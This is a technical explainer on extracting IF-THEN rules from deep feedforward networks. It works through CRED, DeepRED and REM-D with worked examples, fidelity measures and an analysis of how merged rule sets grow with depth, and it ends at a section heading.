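# Layer-by-layer rule extraction from deep feedforward networks

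## What is extracted from a network and how the result is judged

Rule extraction describes a trained neural network with IF-THEN rules that a person can read. A network stores what it has learned in many numerical weights, which are hard to interpret for someone who must decide whether to approve it for use in a hospital or a bank. That person can read, dispute and test a rule such as "IF age > 60 AND blood pressure > 140 THEN high risk". *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) defines the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can understand and that classifies examples as the network does.

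In *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) count 81 distinct methods and date the first to 1988. They found many papers from the 1990s, then a decline and a recent revival. Most of the methods suit only shallow networks. CRED (2001), for instance, works on networks with a single hidden layer. DeepRED (2016) extended it to networks with several hidden layers, which REM-D and ECLAIRE (both 2021) and CGXplain (2023) also handle. All five methods fit decision trees or rules to the activations inside the network, then combine the results into one rule set that leads from the inputs to the predicted class.

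### From a network to a table of examples

A feedforward network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Layer h0 holds the inputs, layers h1 to hd are the hidden layers, and layer h(d+1) holds the outputs, one for each class. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. For an input x, hi(x) stands for all the activations of layer i, so h0(x) is x itself. The network predicts the class with the largest output in h(d+1)(x).

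A second number identifies a neuron within its layer, so h3,2 is the second neuron of layer 3. In a network with only one hidden layer, the layer number is unnecessary, and h1 and h2 are that layer's first and second neurons. The example below uses this shorter form.

Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and two hidden neurons, which compute h1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and h2 = max(0, x2 − x1). The output for class A is h1 + h2, and the output for class B is always 0.5. The network therefore predicts A whenever its inputs differ by more than 0.5. Eight examples produce these activations:

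| Example | x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | Network's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | A |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 | A |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | A |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | B |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | B |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | B |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | B |

The h columns and the last column form an ordinary training table with activations as the features, so any standard learner can be trained on it. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that a network with d hidden layers yields d such tables from the same examples. Nobody has to label anything by hand because the network supplies the classes. The last column can also hold something other than a class. In *DeepRED*, Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016) use it to record whether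 a test on a later layer, such as h2 > 0.35, is true for each example. The learner then predicts the result of that test from the preceding layer.

### How a tree learner produces rules

A decision tree sends an example through a series of tests, each on one column, until the example reaches a leaf, which assigns it a class. Learning algorithms grow such trees greedily. At each node, the algorithm tries the available columns and thresholds, keeps the test that best separates the classes, splits the examples by that test, and repeats the process on each part. It does not revise earlier choices.

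One common measure of "best" is information gain. If p stands for the share of each class in a group, the group's entropy is −Σ p log2 p, which is 1 bit for an even mix of two classes and 0 for a group of one class. The gain of a test is the drop in entropy that it brings, with each new group weighted by its size. The table above holds four As and four Bs and so starts at 1 bit. The test h1 > 0.35 separates examples 1 and 2, both A, from the other six, of which two are A and four are B:

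- entropy of the pair: 0
- entropy of the six: −(1/3) log2(1/3) − (2/3) log2(2/3) = 0.918
- weighted average: (2/8) × 0 + (6/8) × 0.918 = 0.689
- information gain: 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits

No other threshold on h1 does better, and h2 > 0.35 does exactly as well. Suppose the learner takes h1 first. It then splits the remaining six examples on h2 > 0.35, and every leaf holds a single class. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf becomes a rule, with AND between the tests along the way:

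- IF h1 > 0.35 THEN A
- IF h1 ≤ 0.35 AND h2 > 0.35 THEN A
- IF h1 ≤ 0.35 AND h2 ≤ 0.35 THEN B

A single test, such as h1 > 0.35, is a term. The terms between IF and THEN form the premise, which some papers call a clause. The rules together form a rule set. The three rules above are intermediate rules because their premises test hidden activations, so someone who knows only the inputs x1 and x2 cannot apply them yet.

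Rules from one tree never conflict, since each example follows exactly one path. Rules pooled from several trees can overlap or leave some examples uncovered. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues let all matching rules vote, and they assign a default class when no rule matches.

Three tree learners recur in this literature. C4.5, which Quinlan published in 1993 and which DeepRED uses, divides the information gain by the entropy of the split. This gain ratio penalises tests that scatter the examples over many small groups. For the split above, it is 0.311 / 0.811, or 0.38. REM-D and ECLAIRE use C4.5's successor, C5.0. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe C4.5 as less efficient and typically worse. C5.0 also offers "winnowing", which drops unpromising columns before the tree grows. CART, which Breiman and colleagues introduced in 1984, always splits in two and measures impurity as 1 − Σ p²,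 the chance that two random draws from a group differ in class. The split above lowers impurity from 0.5 to 0.333, so CART would choose it or the equally good split on h2. C4.5 and C5.0 also split continuous columns, such as activations, in two, so the choice of criterion probably matters less than when the learner stops.

The main control over stopping is the minimum split size μ. The learner may split a node only if it holds at least μ examples. With μ = 7, the learner in the example would make its first split and then leave the other six examples together as class B. The resulting two rules, with one term each, would differ from the network on examples 3 and 4. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tuned only μ in their main comparisons and left nearly all other settings of C5.0 at their defaults.

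### Fidelity, accuracy and size

Fidelity is the share of examples on which the rule set and the network predict the same class. Accuracy is the share on which the rule set predicts the true class. Both are most informative on examples the learner has not seen, because a tree can fit its training table perfectly and still misclassify other examples. The three rules above agree with the network on all eight examples but not on a new one with inputs 0.7 and 0.3. Its h1 is 0.4, so the rules predict A, while the network, whose boundary lies at 0.5, predicts B.

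When a rule set and its network disagree on an example, the effect on accuracy depends on which one is correct. Suppose a network classifies eight of ten test examples correctly in a task with two classes, and a rule set agrees with it on nine, for a fidelity of 90%. The rule set classifies nine examples correctly if the disagreement falls on one that the network gets wrong, but only seven if it falls on one that the network gets right. In general, the two accuracies can differ by at most the share of disagreements, which is 1 minus the fidelity, so a rule set with perfect fidelity has the same accuracy as the network and makes the same mistakes.

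Rules need high fidelity if they are meant to show what the network does, and high accuracy if they are meant to replace it. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report both measures for this reason. Even high fidelity does not show how the network reaches its answers, because fidelity measures only whether the final classes match.

A rule can also reach high accuracy without distinguishing between classes. In one of their tumour datasets, 91.3% of the examples belong to one class, so a single rule that always predicts that class would be 91.3% accurate. For two-class tasks, they therefore also report the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

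A layer-by-layer method also needs to be compared with a baseline that ignores the layers. The usual one is PedC5.0, which trains C5.0 on the original inputs with the network's predictions as labels. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues on MAGIC, a particle-physics dataset, PedC5.0's rules agreed with the network on 85.4% of test examples and matched the true class on 82.8%. The same group also trained plain C5.0 on the true labels, which shows how well a rule learner does without a network. Zilke and colleagues built their baseline the same way as PedC5.0, but with C4.5.

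The papers measure readability by size. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count the rules and the average number of terms per rule, while Zilke and colleagues count all terms in the rule set. The small rule set above has three rules, five terms and an average length of 1.67. These counts are easy to compare across papers but crude, because a rule set can score well without any reader understanding it. Zilke's master's thesis, *Extracting Rules from Deep Neural Networks*, concedes that there are good objections to using size as the only measure of comprehensibility, but keeps it for simplicity and comparability. Size should also be considered alongside fidelity, since a single default rule is the shortest possible rule set, however poorly it matches the network.

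### The taxonomy of 1995

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the classification that most later authors use. It sorts methods by the form and quality of their rules, the amount of computation they need, how well they carry over to other networks, and their "translucency", which is how much they use the network's internal structure. Rule quality covers accuracy, fidelity, comprehensibility and consistency. Rules are consistent if networks from different training runs yield rule sets that classify new examples alike.

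Rule extraction methods are commonly classified by translucency, which is how much they use the network's internals. A pedagogical method, such as PedC5.0, uses only the network's inputs and predictions. A decompositional method also uses the internals, typically by deriving rules for each hidden and output neuron and then joining them. Eclectic methods mix the two approaches. The boundaries between these categories are not strict. Validity interval analysis, a method from the 1990s, checks rules by propagating ranges of values through the network. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues classify it as pedagogical, while El Mekkaoui and colleagues classify it as eclectic.

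CRED, DeepRED, REM-D and ECLAIRE are usually called decompositional, but they differ a good deal from older methods with that label. The KT method of 1994, for example, uses a neuron's weights to search for combinations of inputs that push it over its threshold. With n binary inputs, there can be 2^n combinations to try. The tree-based methods don't use the weights. At each step, a learner derives rules from a table of recorded activations, which is the pedagogical procedure applied to one part of the network at a time. El Mekkaoui and colleagues account for this by treating the trees as proxies, or simple stand-in models, fitted to hidden and output neurons instead of to the whole network. These methods could fairly be called hybrid, although that is not the official label.

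The methods therefore do not depend on a particular activation function, and they avoid the search through combinations of weights. Older decompositional methods often had to treat each neuron as on or off, whereas the thresholds in a tree are learned from the examples. However, the quality of the rules is limited by the quality of the examples. In the small network above, the learner set the threshold at 0.35 because no example fell between 0.1 and 0.6, although the weights give a threshold of 0.5.

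### Two reasons to use the hidden layers

PedC5.0 is simple and fast, so the extra work of going through every layer needs a justification. Zilke and colleagues give two reasons for it. One is that hidden neurons may hold useful intermediate features, which the network builds by combining raw inputs. Zilke illustrates this with handwritten digits. Suppose one hidden neuron responds to a circle in the upper half of the image and another to a circle in the lower half. When both respond, the digit is an 8, and when only the upper one does, it may be a 9. A rule over those two activations would be far shorter than one over 784 pixels. These neurons are hypothetical, and training does not guarantee that a real neuron will correspond to anything a person could name.

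The other reason is that the layers may break a target that a tree cannot learn into parts that it can learn, as in the eight examples above. On the raw inputs, every threshold on x1 or x2 leaves as many As as Bs on each side, so every split has zero information gain and a greedy learner has no basis for choosing among them. On the hidden activations, the first split gains 0.311 bits. The step from the inputs to the hidden layer is also easy. If the learner has to predict whether h1 > 0.35, the test x1 > 0.5 also gains 0.311 bits, and one more split completes the rule IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN h1 > 0.35.

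The example is contrived, with perfectly balanced inputs and hidden neurons that compute exactly the right differences. Before their experiments, Zilke and colleagues predicted that DeepRED would do better on concepts that a simple tree cannot capture, and that the pedagogical baseline could do better where a tree easily learns the task from the inputs.

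## Extracting rules term by term with CRED, DeepRED and REM-D

The intermediate rules for the small network above still have to be turned into rules over its inputs. In 2001, Makoto Sato and Hiroshi Tsukimoto published a method for doing this called CRED (Continuous/discrete Rule Extractor via Decision tree induction). For each test on a hidden activation, CRED learns rules that predict the test's result from the inputs, then replaces the test with those rules. DeepRED and REM-D apply the same idea to networks with several hidden layers. All three methods use term-wise substitution, replacing each term of a premise separately and then combining the replacements.

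### CRED on one hidden layer

Zilke and colleagues describe CRED as a three-step procedure. First, it runs C4.5 on a table of each training example's hidden activations and class, which gives a tree with tests on hidden neurons and classes at its leaves. Then, for each term in the rules from that tree, it grows another tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether the term is true or false. Finally, it merges the two sets of rules.

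Their example has two hidden neurons, h1 and h2, and two inputs. Input i0 is a number, and i1 takes one of the values a, b and c. The tree over the hidden layer sends every example with h2 ≤ 0.5 to class 2. It splits the others on h1, with h1 ≤ 0.6 leading to class 1 and h1 > 0.6 to class 2. Class 1 therefore has a single intermediate rule:

- IF h2 > 0.5 AND h1 ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

The rule has two terms, so CRED grows two trees over the inputs. The tree for h2 > 0.5 splits on i0 at 0.5 and then divides the examples with low i0 by their value of i1. Only i1 = c leads to h2 ≤ 0.5. The other three paths lead to h2 > 0.5, and each gives a rule with one of these premises:

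- i0 > 0.5
- i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = a
- i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = b

The DeepRED paper gives no rules for h1 ≤ 0.6. Two invented ones can complete the example:

- IF i0 > 0.7 THEN h1 ≤ 0.6 (invented)
- IF i0 ≤ 0.7 AND i1 = b THEN h1 ≤ 0.6 (invented)

An input belongs to class 1 if it satisfies any of the three premises for h2 > 0.5 and also either of the two for h1 ≤ 0.6. A rule premise can only join its terms with AND, so merging has to write out every pairing as a separate rule. The set of all pairings is the Cartesian product, and here it has 3 × 2 = 6 members:

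| Premise for h2 > 0.5 | Premise for h1 ≤ 0.6 | Combined premise |
|---|---|---|
| i0 > 0.5 | i0 > 0.7 | i0 > 0.7 |
| i0 > 0.5 | i0 ≤ 0.7 AND i1 = b | i0 > 0.5 AND i0 ≤ 0.7 AND i1 = b |
| i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = a | i0 > 0.7 | Contradiction: i0 at most 0.5 and above 0.7 |
| i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = a | i0 ≤ 0.7 AND i1 = b | Contradiction: i1 equal to both a and b |
| i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = b | i0 > 0.7 | Contradiction: i0 at most 0.5 and above 0.7 |
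| i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = b | i0 ≤ 0.7 AND i1 = b | i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = b |

Three of the six combinations contradict themselves, and no input can ever satisfy them. The other three become the rules for class 1:

- IF i0 > 0.7 THEN class 1
- IF i0 > 0.5 AND i0 ≤ 0.7 AND i1 = b THEN class 1
- IF i0 ≤ 0.5 AND i1 = b THEN class 1

In his thesis, Zilke finishes the example by assuming instead that the only rule for h1 ≤ 0.6 has the premise i0 ≤ 0.4. Of the three resulting combinations, the one with i0 > 0.5 is contradictory, and the other two simplify to (i0 ≤ 0.4 AND i1 = a) and (i0 ≤ 0.4 AND i1 = b).

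In both versions, contradictions arise because the two trees test the same inputs. If the tree for h1 ≤ 0.6 had tested two other inputs, its premises could not have contradicted a test on i0 or i1, and all six combinations would have remained. Merging therefore produces the most rules when different hidden neurons depend on different inputs.

Zilke and colleagues note that the merged rules for a class never overlap, so at most one of them applies to any input. Any two of these rules use different premises for at least one term. Those premises come from different paths of the same tree, and an input can follow only one path.

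Each tree that CRED builds over the inputs predicts only whether a hidden neuron's activation lies above or below one threshold. If the rules for the classes tested h2 at both 0.5 and 0.8, CRED would need a separate tree for each threshold, and the two trees would still not describe how h2 varies below 0.5.

### The small network, from inputs to class

The same steps complete the example with eight training examples and two hidden neurons. Its intermediate rules for class A were IF h1 > 0.35 and IF h1 ≤ 0.35 AND h2 > 0.35. The term h1 > 0.35 is true for examples 1 and 2 only, and h2 > 0.35 is true for examples 3 and 4 only. If C4.5 splits on x1 first in both trees, it finds these rules:

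- IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN h1 > 0.35
- IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 THEN h1 ≤ 0.35
- IF x1 ≤ 0.5 THEN h1 ≤ 0.35
- IF x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 THEN h2 > 0.35

The intermediate rule with the single term h1 > 0.35 has only one replacement. The rule with two terms has two combinations, since two premises lead to h1 ≤ 0.35. One of them requires x1 to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.5, so it drops out. Two rules for class A remain:

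- IF x1 > 0.5 AND x2 ≤ 0.5 THEN A
- IF x1 ≤ 0.5 AND x2 > 0.5 THEN A

With B as the default, these rules classify all eight examples as the network does. C4.5 could not have found them from the raw inputs alone.

They are less faithful to the network on other inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network predicts A when they differ by more than 0.5, which happens for 25% of inputs. The intermediate rules predict A when they differ by more than 0.35, which happens for 42.25% of inputs, and the merged rules predict A for 50%. Both sets of rules predict A for every input that the network assigns to A, so the fidelity of the intermediate rules is 100 − (42.25 − 25) = 82.75%, and that of the merged rules is 75%. The trees between the hidden layer and the class reduce fidelity by 17.25 percentage points, and the trees between the inputs and the hidden layer reduce it by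 another 7.75.

More examples near the boundary would improve both steps, but the trees would need more splits. The network's boundary is diagonal, and a tree can only approximate a diagonal with a staircase of tests on single inputs. Zilke gives the example of checking whether one number is at least as large as another. A single neuron can do this exactly, while C4.5 may in the worst case need a split for every training example. He also cites a warning from the 1990s that approximate extraction methods "can suffer from cumulative errors" when there are several layers. But errors at different layers can also cancel out, so fidelity does not necessarily fall at every step.

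### Removing contradictions and redundant terms

Merging can produce premises that are unsatisfiable, like the three contradictions in the table, or that contain redundant terms, which other terms already imply. For example, i0 > 0.5 is redundant in a premise that also contains i0 > 0.7.

A program can find both by looking at one column at a time. For a numeric column, it keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit in the premise and drops the others. If the remaining lower limit is at or above the upper limit, the program deletes the whole rule. Shams, Dimanov and colleagues give examples with a patient's age in *REM*, the 2021 publication that introduced REM-D. A rule that requires an age above 65 and at most 46 can never apply. In a rule that requires an age above 65 and above 67, only the limit of 67 matters.

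After this clean-up, a premise contains at most two terms for each numerical column, however many layers of substitution it has gone through. The deletions don't change any prediction, because an unsatisfiable rule never applies and a redundant term never excludes an example that satisfies the other terms. They also take little computation, since the program goes through the terms of each rule only once. Pruning also makes a rule set smaller, but it can change the rule set's predictions.

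The clean-up is limited because it examines each premise on its own. In the worked merge, two of the three final rules apply when i1 = b, one for values of i0 up to 0.5 and the other for values from 0.5 to 0.7. A person would write them as one rule, IF i0 ≤ 0.7 AND i1 = b THEN class 1. The rules for class 1 would then have the same premises as the two invented rules for h1 ≤ 0.6, because every input that satisfies either of those also satisfies h2 > 0.5. The three rules for h2 > 0.5 therefore add only an unnecessary split at i0 = 0.5. According to Zilke, the version of CRED by Sato and Tsukimoto included a mechanism for simplifying rules, but Zilke and colleagues implemented only the two deletions in DeepRED.

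The check also does not detect combinations of activations that the network cannot produce. In the small network, h1 is positive only when x1 is larger than x2, and h2 only when x2 is larger than x1, so a premise with h1 > 0.35 AND h2 > 0.35 can never be true. It still passes the check because the two terms concern different columns, and a method with more layers to process would keep replacing its terms.

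### DeepRED on several hidden layers

CRED's trees connect the hidden layer directly to the inputs. DeepRED (Zilke et al., 2016) adds a set of trees for each additional hidden layer. Each set predicts the outcomes of tests on one layer from the activations of the layer before it.

DeepRED starts by passing the training examples through the network and recording the activations of every layer. It then deals with one class at a time. For each class it begins with a rule that requires no learning: if the output neuron for the class exceeds 0.5, the network predicts that class. The single term in this rule is the target of the first tree, and DeepRED works backwards from there. In a network with two hidden layers, it goes through three stages for each class:

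| Stage | Columns | Target | Runs of C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From layer 2 to the output | Activations of layer 2 | Whether the class's output neuron exceeds 0.5 | One |
| From layer 1 to layer 2 | Activations of layer 1 | Whether a term on layer 2 is true | One for each distinct term on layer 2 |
| From the inputs to layer 1 | Inputs | Whether a term on layer 1 is true | One for each distinct term on layer 1 |

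DeepRED removes duplicate terms before it calls C4.5, which saves a good deal of work because the same term usually occurs in several rules. The test at a tree node appears in the premise of every path through that node. In the small network, for example, h1 ≤ 0.35 occurs in two of the three intermediate rules. Each call still uses all the available training examples, so the running time also depends strongly on the size of the training set, as Zilke observes.

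He also points out that working backwards lets DeepRED describe only the neurons that appear in a tree for the following layer. If a layer has 100 neurons and the tree tests five of them, DeepRED never grows a tree for the other 95. If extraction started at the inputs, there would be no way to know which neurons and thresholds would be needed later.

The threshold of 0.5 on the output neuron suits tasks with two classes, because if the two outputs add up to 1, the predicted class is always the one above 0.5. With three classes, the outputs might be 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The network would predict the class with 0.4, but DeepRED would label the example as negative for all three classes and train its trees on labels that don't match the network's prediction. Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED only on tasks with two classes.

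These stages follow the prose of the DeepRED paper because the layer indices in its pseudocode are inconsistent. In the pass for layer j, the columns come from layer j − 1 and the targets from layer j in the comments, but from layers j and j + 1 in the formulas. The loop also makes only d passes, although a network with d hidden layers has d + 1 pairs of neighbouring layers, counting the inputs and outputs. An implementation based on the formulas would therefore never reach the inputs, and one based on the comments would never learn the rules that lead from the last hidden layer to the class. The error is probably typographical, since the earlier pseudocode in Zilke's thesis pairs the layers consistently.

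After building all the trees, DeepRED merges their rules. It starts with the rules that predict the class from the last hidden layer and replaces their terms with rules over the previous layer, producing rules that predict the class from that previous layer. It then deletes unsatisfiable rules and redundant terms, and repeats the process one layer further back until every term tests an input.

It matters that the deletions happen after every layer and not only at the end. In a set of slides on DeepRED, Zilke and colleagues show sample rules for a network with two hidden layers. One of them predicts an output of 0:

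- IF h2,1 > 0.6 AND h2,4 > 0.3 THEN output 0

The slides give one rule over the first hidden layer for each of its terms:

- IF h1,2 ≤ 0.4 AND h1,1 ≤ 0.4 THEN h2,1 > 0.6
- IF h1,2 > 0.4 AND h1,10 > 0.1 THEN h2,4 > 0.3

The combined premise requires h1,2 to be both at most 0.4 and above 0.4, so DeepRED can discard it before rewriting it in terms of the inputs. Otherwise, DeepRED would have to replace four terms. With three replacement premises for each, it would write out 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations and gain no usable rules. Zilke and colleagues report that deleting such premises "drastically" reduced time and memory, although many of their runs still failed for lack of memory.

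If the slide showed the only rules for the two terms, the rule for output 0 would disappear. This cannot happen when both trees fit the training examples perfectly and at least one example makes both terms true, because that example would satisfy both replacement premises. But C4.5 usually stops before the fit is perfect, and it grows each tree independently, so two terms that are often true together may have incompatible premises.

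Before any of these steps, DeepRED can also remove unimportant inputs from the network with a technique borrowed from another method, RxREN.

### What happens to the hidden features

One reason for going through the hidden layers was to expose intermediate features. DeepRED finds rules for the hidden neurons that might represent these features, but merging eliminates those rules and leaves only tests on inputs. A reader of the final rules cannot tell which tests belonged together in a hidden neuron.

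Zilke acknowledges that DeepRED gathers this information and then discards it. He suggests a variant that would put brackets around the terms that came from the same neuron. A neuron he describes elsewhere in the thesis shows what the brackets might add. It receives signals from two others, one active when inputs i1 and i2 are both true and the other when both are false. It is active when neither of those two is, that is, when exactly one of i1 and i2 is true. With brackets, its rule would read "not (both true) and not (both false)". After merging, the reader would find two rules, "IF i1 AND NOT i2" and "IF NOT i1 AND i2".

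In this case, the merged rules are at least as clear as the version with brackets, but they show what the neuron computes and not how. Zilke left the variant to future research for two reasons. The brackets would prevent DeepRED from deleting some redundant terms, so the rule set would probably contain more and longer rules. Each additional layer would also add a level of brackets, which would become hard to follow in a deep network.

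To understand a particular neuron, he proposes the simpler option of using the intermediate rules directly. A tree over the preceding layer describes the neuron in terms of its immediate inputs. Merging rules from that neuron, instead of from an output, can describe it in terms of an earlier layer or the network's own inputs. Hidden features can therefore be examined one at a time, but the rule set that DeepRED returns does not include them.

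### The two changes in REM-D

REM-D is the part of REM that extracts rules from neural networks. Shams and colleagues developed REM for breast cancer data, so that clinicians could combine a network's rules with rules from other models and from medical guidelines. REM-D follows DeepRED's overall plan. It handles one class at a time, works backwards from the output, grows one tree for each distinct term, and forms the same Cartesian products. It differs in its tree learner and in when it makes the substitutions.

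The new learner is C5.0, which takes less time and memory than C4.5 and, according to Shams and colleagues, produces smaller and more accurate rule sets. It prunes branches that barely affect the number of errors, turns the remaining tree into rules, and then removes terms that contribute little to the rules' accuracy. Its winnowing option scores each column by how much the training error would rise without it.

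These savings add up because the method calls the learner so often. Smaller intermediate rule sets also reduce the work of merging. If C5.0 had found two premises for h2 > 0.5 in the worked example instead of three, the method would have had four combinations to check instead of six.

Dropping a term from a rule makes it apply to more examples, so two rules from the same tree may then apply to the same one. As a result, the merged rules for a class can overlap, which they could not do in DeepRED. REM-D settles conflicts between classes by a vote of all matching rules, so an example that satisfies three overlapping rules for one class and one rule for another goes to the class with three, even if those three rules are nearly the same.

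The other change concerns when the rules come together. DeepRED first extracts and stores the intermediate rules for all layers and merges them at the end. REM-D substitutes each layer's rules as soon as it has them. At any moment it holds one rule set that leads from the current layer to the class. To move back a layer, it takes the following steps:

1. It collects the distinct terms in the current rule set.
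2. It runs C5.0 once for each term, on the activations of the preceding layer.
3. It replaces the terms with the new rules and forms all the combinations.
4. It deletes unsatisfiable rules and redundant terms.

One advantage of REM-D is that it does not have to keep the intermediate rules for every layer in memory. It also never grows trees for terms that merging and cleaning would remove. In the worked merge, suppose that i0 and i1 were neurons in an earlier hidden layer, and that a and b stood for ranges of activation. The rules for h2 > 0.5 and h1 ≤ 0.6 contain six distinct terms: i0 > 0.5, i0 ≤ 0.5, i0 > 0.7, i0 ≤ 0.7, i1 = a and i1 = b. DeepRED would grow a tree for each of them. REM-D would grow only five, because both combinations with i1 = a contradict themselves and are removed. The saving is small here, but every unnecessary tree would introduce terms of its own, and each of those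 would require a tree at the next layer back.

The saving in memory is harder to judge from the description alone. The intermediate rule sets that DeepRED stores are fairly compact because it has not yet multiplied them out. The merged rule set becomes large, and REM-D has to store that too. Most of DeepRED's memory failures occurred during merging, according to Zilke and colleagues, so storing fewer intermediate rules would not by itself have prevented them.

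Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of early substitution by giving DeepRED the same C5.0 learner as REM-D, so the main remaining difference was the timing of the substitutions. REM-D was faster on all six of their tasks and used less memory on five. The comparison is cleanest on the four tasks where both methods had the same minimum split size.

In principle, early substitution should reduce the computation needed for extraction without changing the result. The tree for a term depends only on that term and the recorded activations, so it is the same whether the method grows it before or after merging the later layers. The additional trees that DeepRED grows are for terms that it later discards. Yet in the same experiments, the two methods returned rule sets of different average sizes even when they had the same minimum split size. The programs or their runs must have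 differed in something besides the order of the steps, but the published descriptions do not identify it.

### What REM-D leaves unchanged

Neither the choice of learner nor the timing of the substitution affects how the rules combine. A term with three replacement premises and a term with two still produce six combinations. Shams and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the work still grows exponentially with both the number of layers and the number of terms in a rule. They add that C5.0's pruning usually keeps the work well below that limit, but accept that extraction can become infeasible on large datasets.

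The approximations also still build on one another. REM-D learns the rules for an early layer to predict tests from a tree over a later layer, and that tree is itself only an approximation. If C5.0 misplaces a threshold near the output, the trees for all earlier layers are trained to reproduce it. They cannot correct it, because they are not trained on the network's prediction. In the small network, for example, the threshold on h1 was 0.35 instead of 0.5, and even a perfect set of rules for h1 > 0.35 would have left fidelity at 82.75%.

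Both methods have to process the layers in order, because the terms to explain at one layer come from the rules for the next. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues point out that this prevents a computer from working on several layers at once. It can still work on several classes at once, as Shams and colleagues suggest for tasks with many classes, because the rules for one class do not depend on those for another. The trees for different terms in one layer are also independent, so a computer can build them at the same time. Parallel processing would shorten the time needed to build the trees, but it would not reduce the number of combinations that merging produces.

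## Why merged rule sets grow with depth

If two terms in a rule have N1 and N2 replacement premises, term-wise substitution turns that rule into N1 × N2 rules, as with the six combinations in the worked merge. In a network with several hidden layers, the extraction repeats this step at every layer, each time starting with more and longer rules.

### From one rule to millions

Suppose every term can be replaced by any of b premises, each with c terms. A rule with L terms then becomes b^L rules, each with cL terms. The next substitution turns each of those into b^(cL) rules.

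Take a network with three hidden layers, and start from a single rule with two terms on the third. If b is 3 and c is 2, substitution without any cleaning gives these numbers:

| Layer that the rules test | Number of rules | Terms in each rule |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 3^2 = 9 | 4 |
| Hidden layer 1 | 9 × 3^4 = 729 | 8 |
| Inputs | 729 × 3^8 = 4,782,969 | 16 |

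The exponents add up to 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, which gives 3^14 = 4,782,969 rules. A fourth hidden layer would add 16 to the exponent and bring the total to about 206 trillion. Much of this growth comes from the length of the premises. If every replacement premise had only one term, the rules would stay the same length, and the same three substitutions would produce 3^6 = 729 rules.

Shams and colleagues' complexity analysis of REM-D has the same kind of exponent. They give the work of one substitution as x × z^y, where x is the number of rules, y the largest number of terms in a rule and z the largest number of replacements for a term. A tree grown on more examples can have longer paths, so y can increase with training set size as well as depth. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues describe the running time of both DeepRED and REM-D as exponential in training set size and depth.

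### What keeps real rule sets smaller

In practice, rule sets are far smaller than the figures in the table. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues applied REM-D to a network with three hidden layers, trained on the synthetic XOR task, the rule sets averaged 3,337 rules of about 4.5 terms each.

Cleaning accounts for part of the difference. It removes contradictory rules and redundant terms, and having fewer terms lowers the exponent for the next substitution. Suppose that cleaning deletes a third of the combinations after each substitution and leaves three terms in each remaining rule. The first substitution then leaves 6 rules, the second 6 × 3^3 × 2/3 = 108, and the third 108 × 3^3 × 2/3 = 1,944, about 2,500 times fewer than without cleaning. Cleaning is more effective when layers are narrow, because trees with few neurons to split on often test the same ones. Over a layer with five neurons,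 a clean rule can have at most ten terms.

Tree size also matters because it determines b and c. Zilke and colleagues limited DeepRED's trees to a depth of ten, so no replacement premise could have more than ten terms. But a tree of that depth can still have 1,024 leaves, so the limit alone does not keep the merged rule set small.

REM-D and DeepRED depend on small trees to run in reasonable time. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues controlled tree size through the minimum split size μ. On XOR, with 800 training examples per run, neither method finished within six hours when μ was below 25. On MAGIC, which has 19,020 examples, they found it extremely hard to get reasonable extraction times with μ below 500. Some runs on the larger datasets exceeded the time limit because the finished rule sets were too large to apply to examples quickly.

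### Why there are far fewer trees than merged rules

A term needs only one tree, however many merged rules contain it. In the example with three hidden layers, the initial rule has two terms and so needs two trees over layer 2. Each tree gives three premises of two terms each, so the two trees give at most 12 distinct terms, which need 12 trees over layer 1. Those 12 trees give at most 72 distinct terms, which need 72 trees over the inputs. The total is at most 86 trees, with 258 replacement rules and 516 terms. Merging them produces 4,782,969 rules with more than 76 million terms.

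The number of trees still grows sixfold with each layer in this example, and it can grow faster. Shams and colleagues point out that an unpruned tree on n examples can have n leaves and n − 1 tests, and that each test may need its own tree at the next layer back. With k hidden layers, the number of trees can therefore reach the order of n^k.

That estimate is pessimistic for narrow layers. A threshold on one neuron can divide n examples into two groups in at most n − 1 ways, so a layer with m neurons has at most m(n − 1) different tests. This limit applies to each layer separately and does not rise with depth. The limit on merged rules is much higher because one rule can combine tests on all m neurons.

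A method could therefore stop before merging and present the trees, but the reader would then have to follow an input through several layers of tests on neurons that have no obvious meaning. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (2020) cites this kind of hierarchy as a reason why explaining a deep network's features from end to end "seems impractical". Its experiments still found highly explainable rules for some individual layers, and it suggests using such rules in a modular explanation.

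### DeepRED's failed runs

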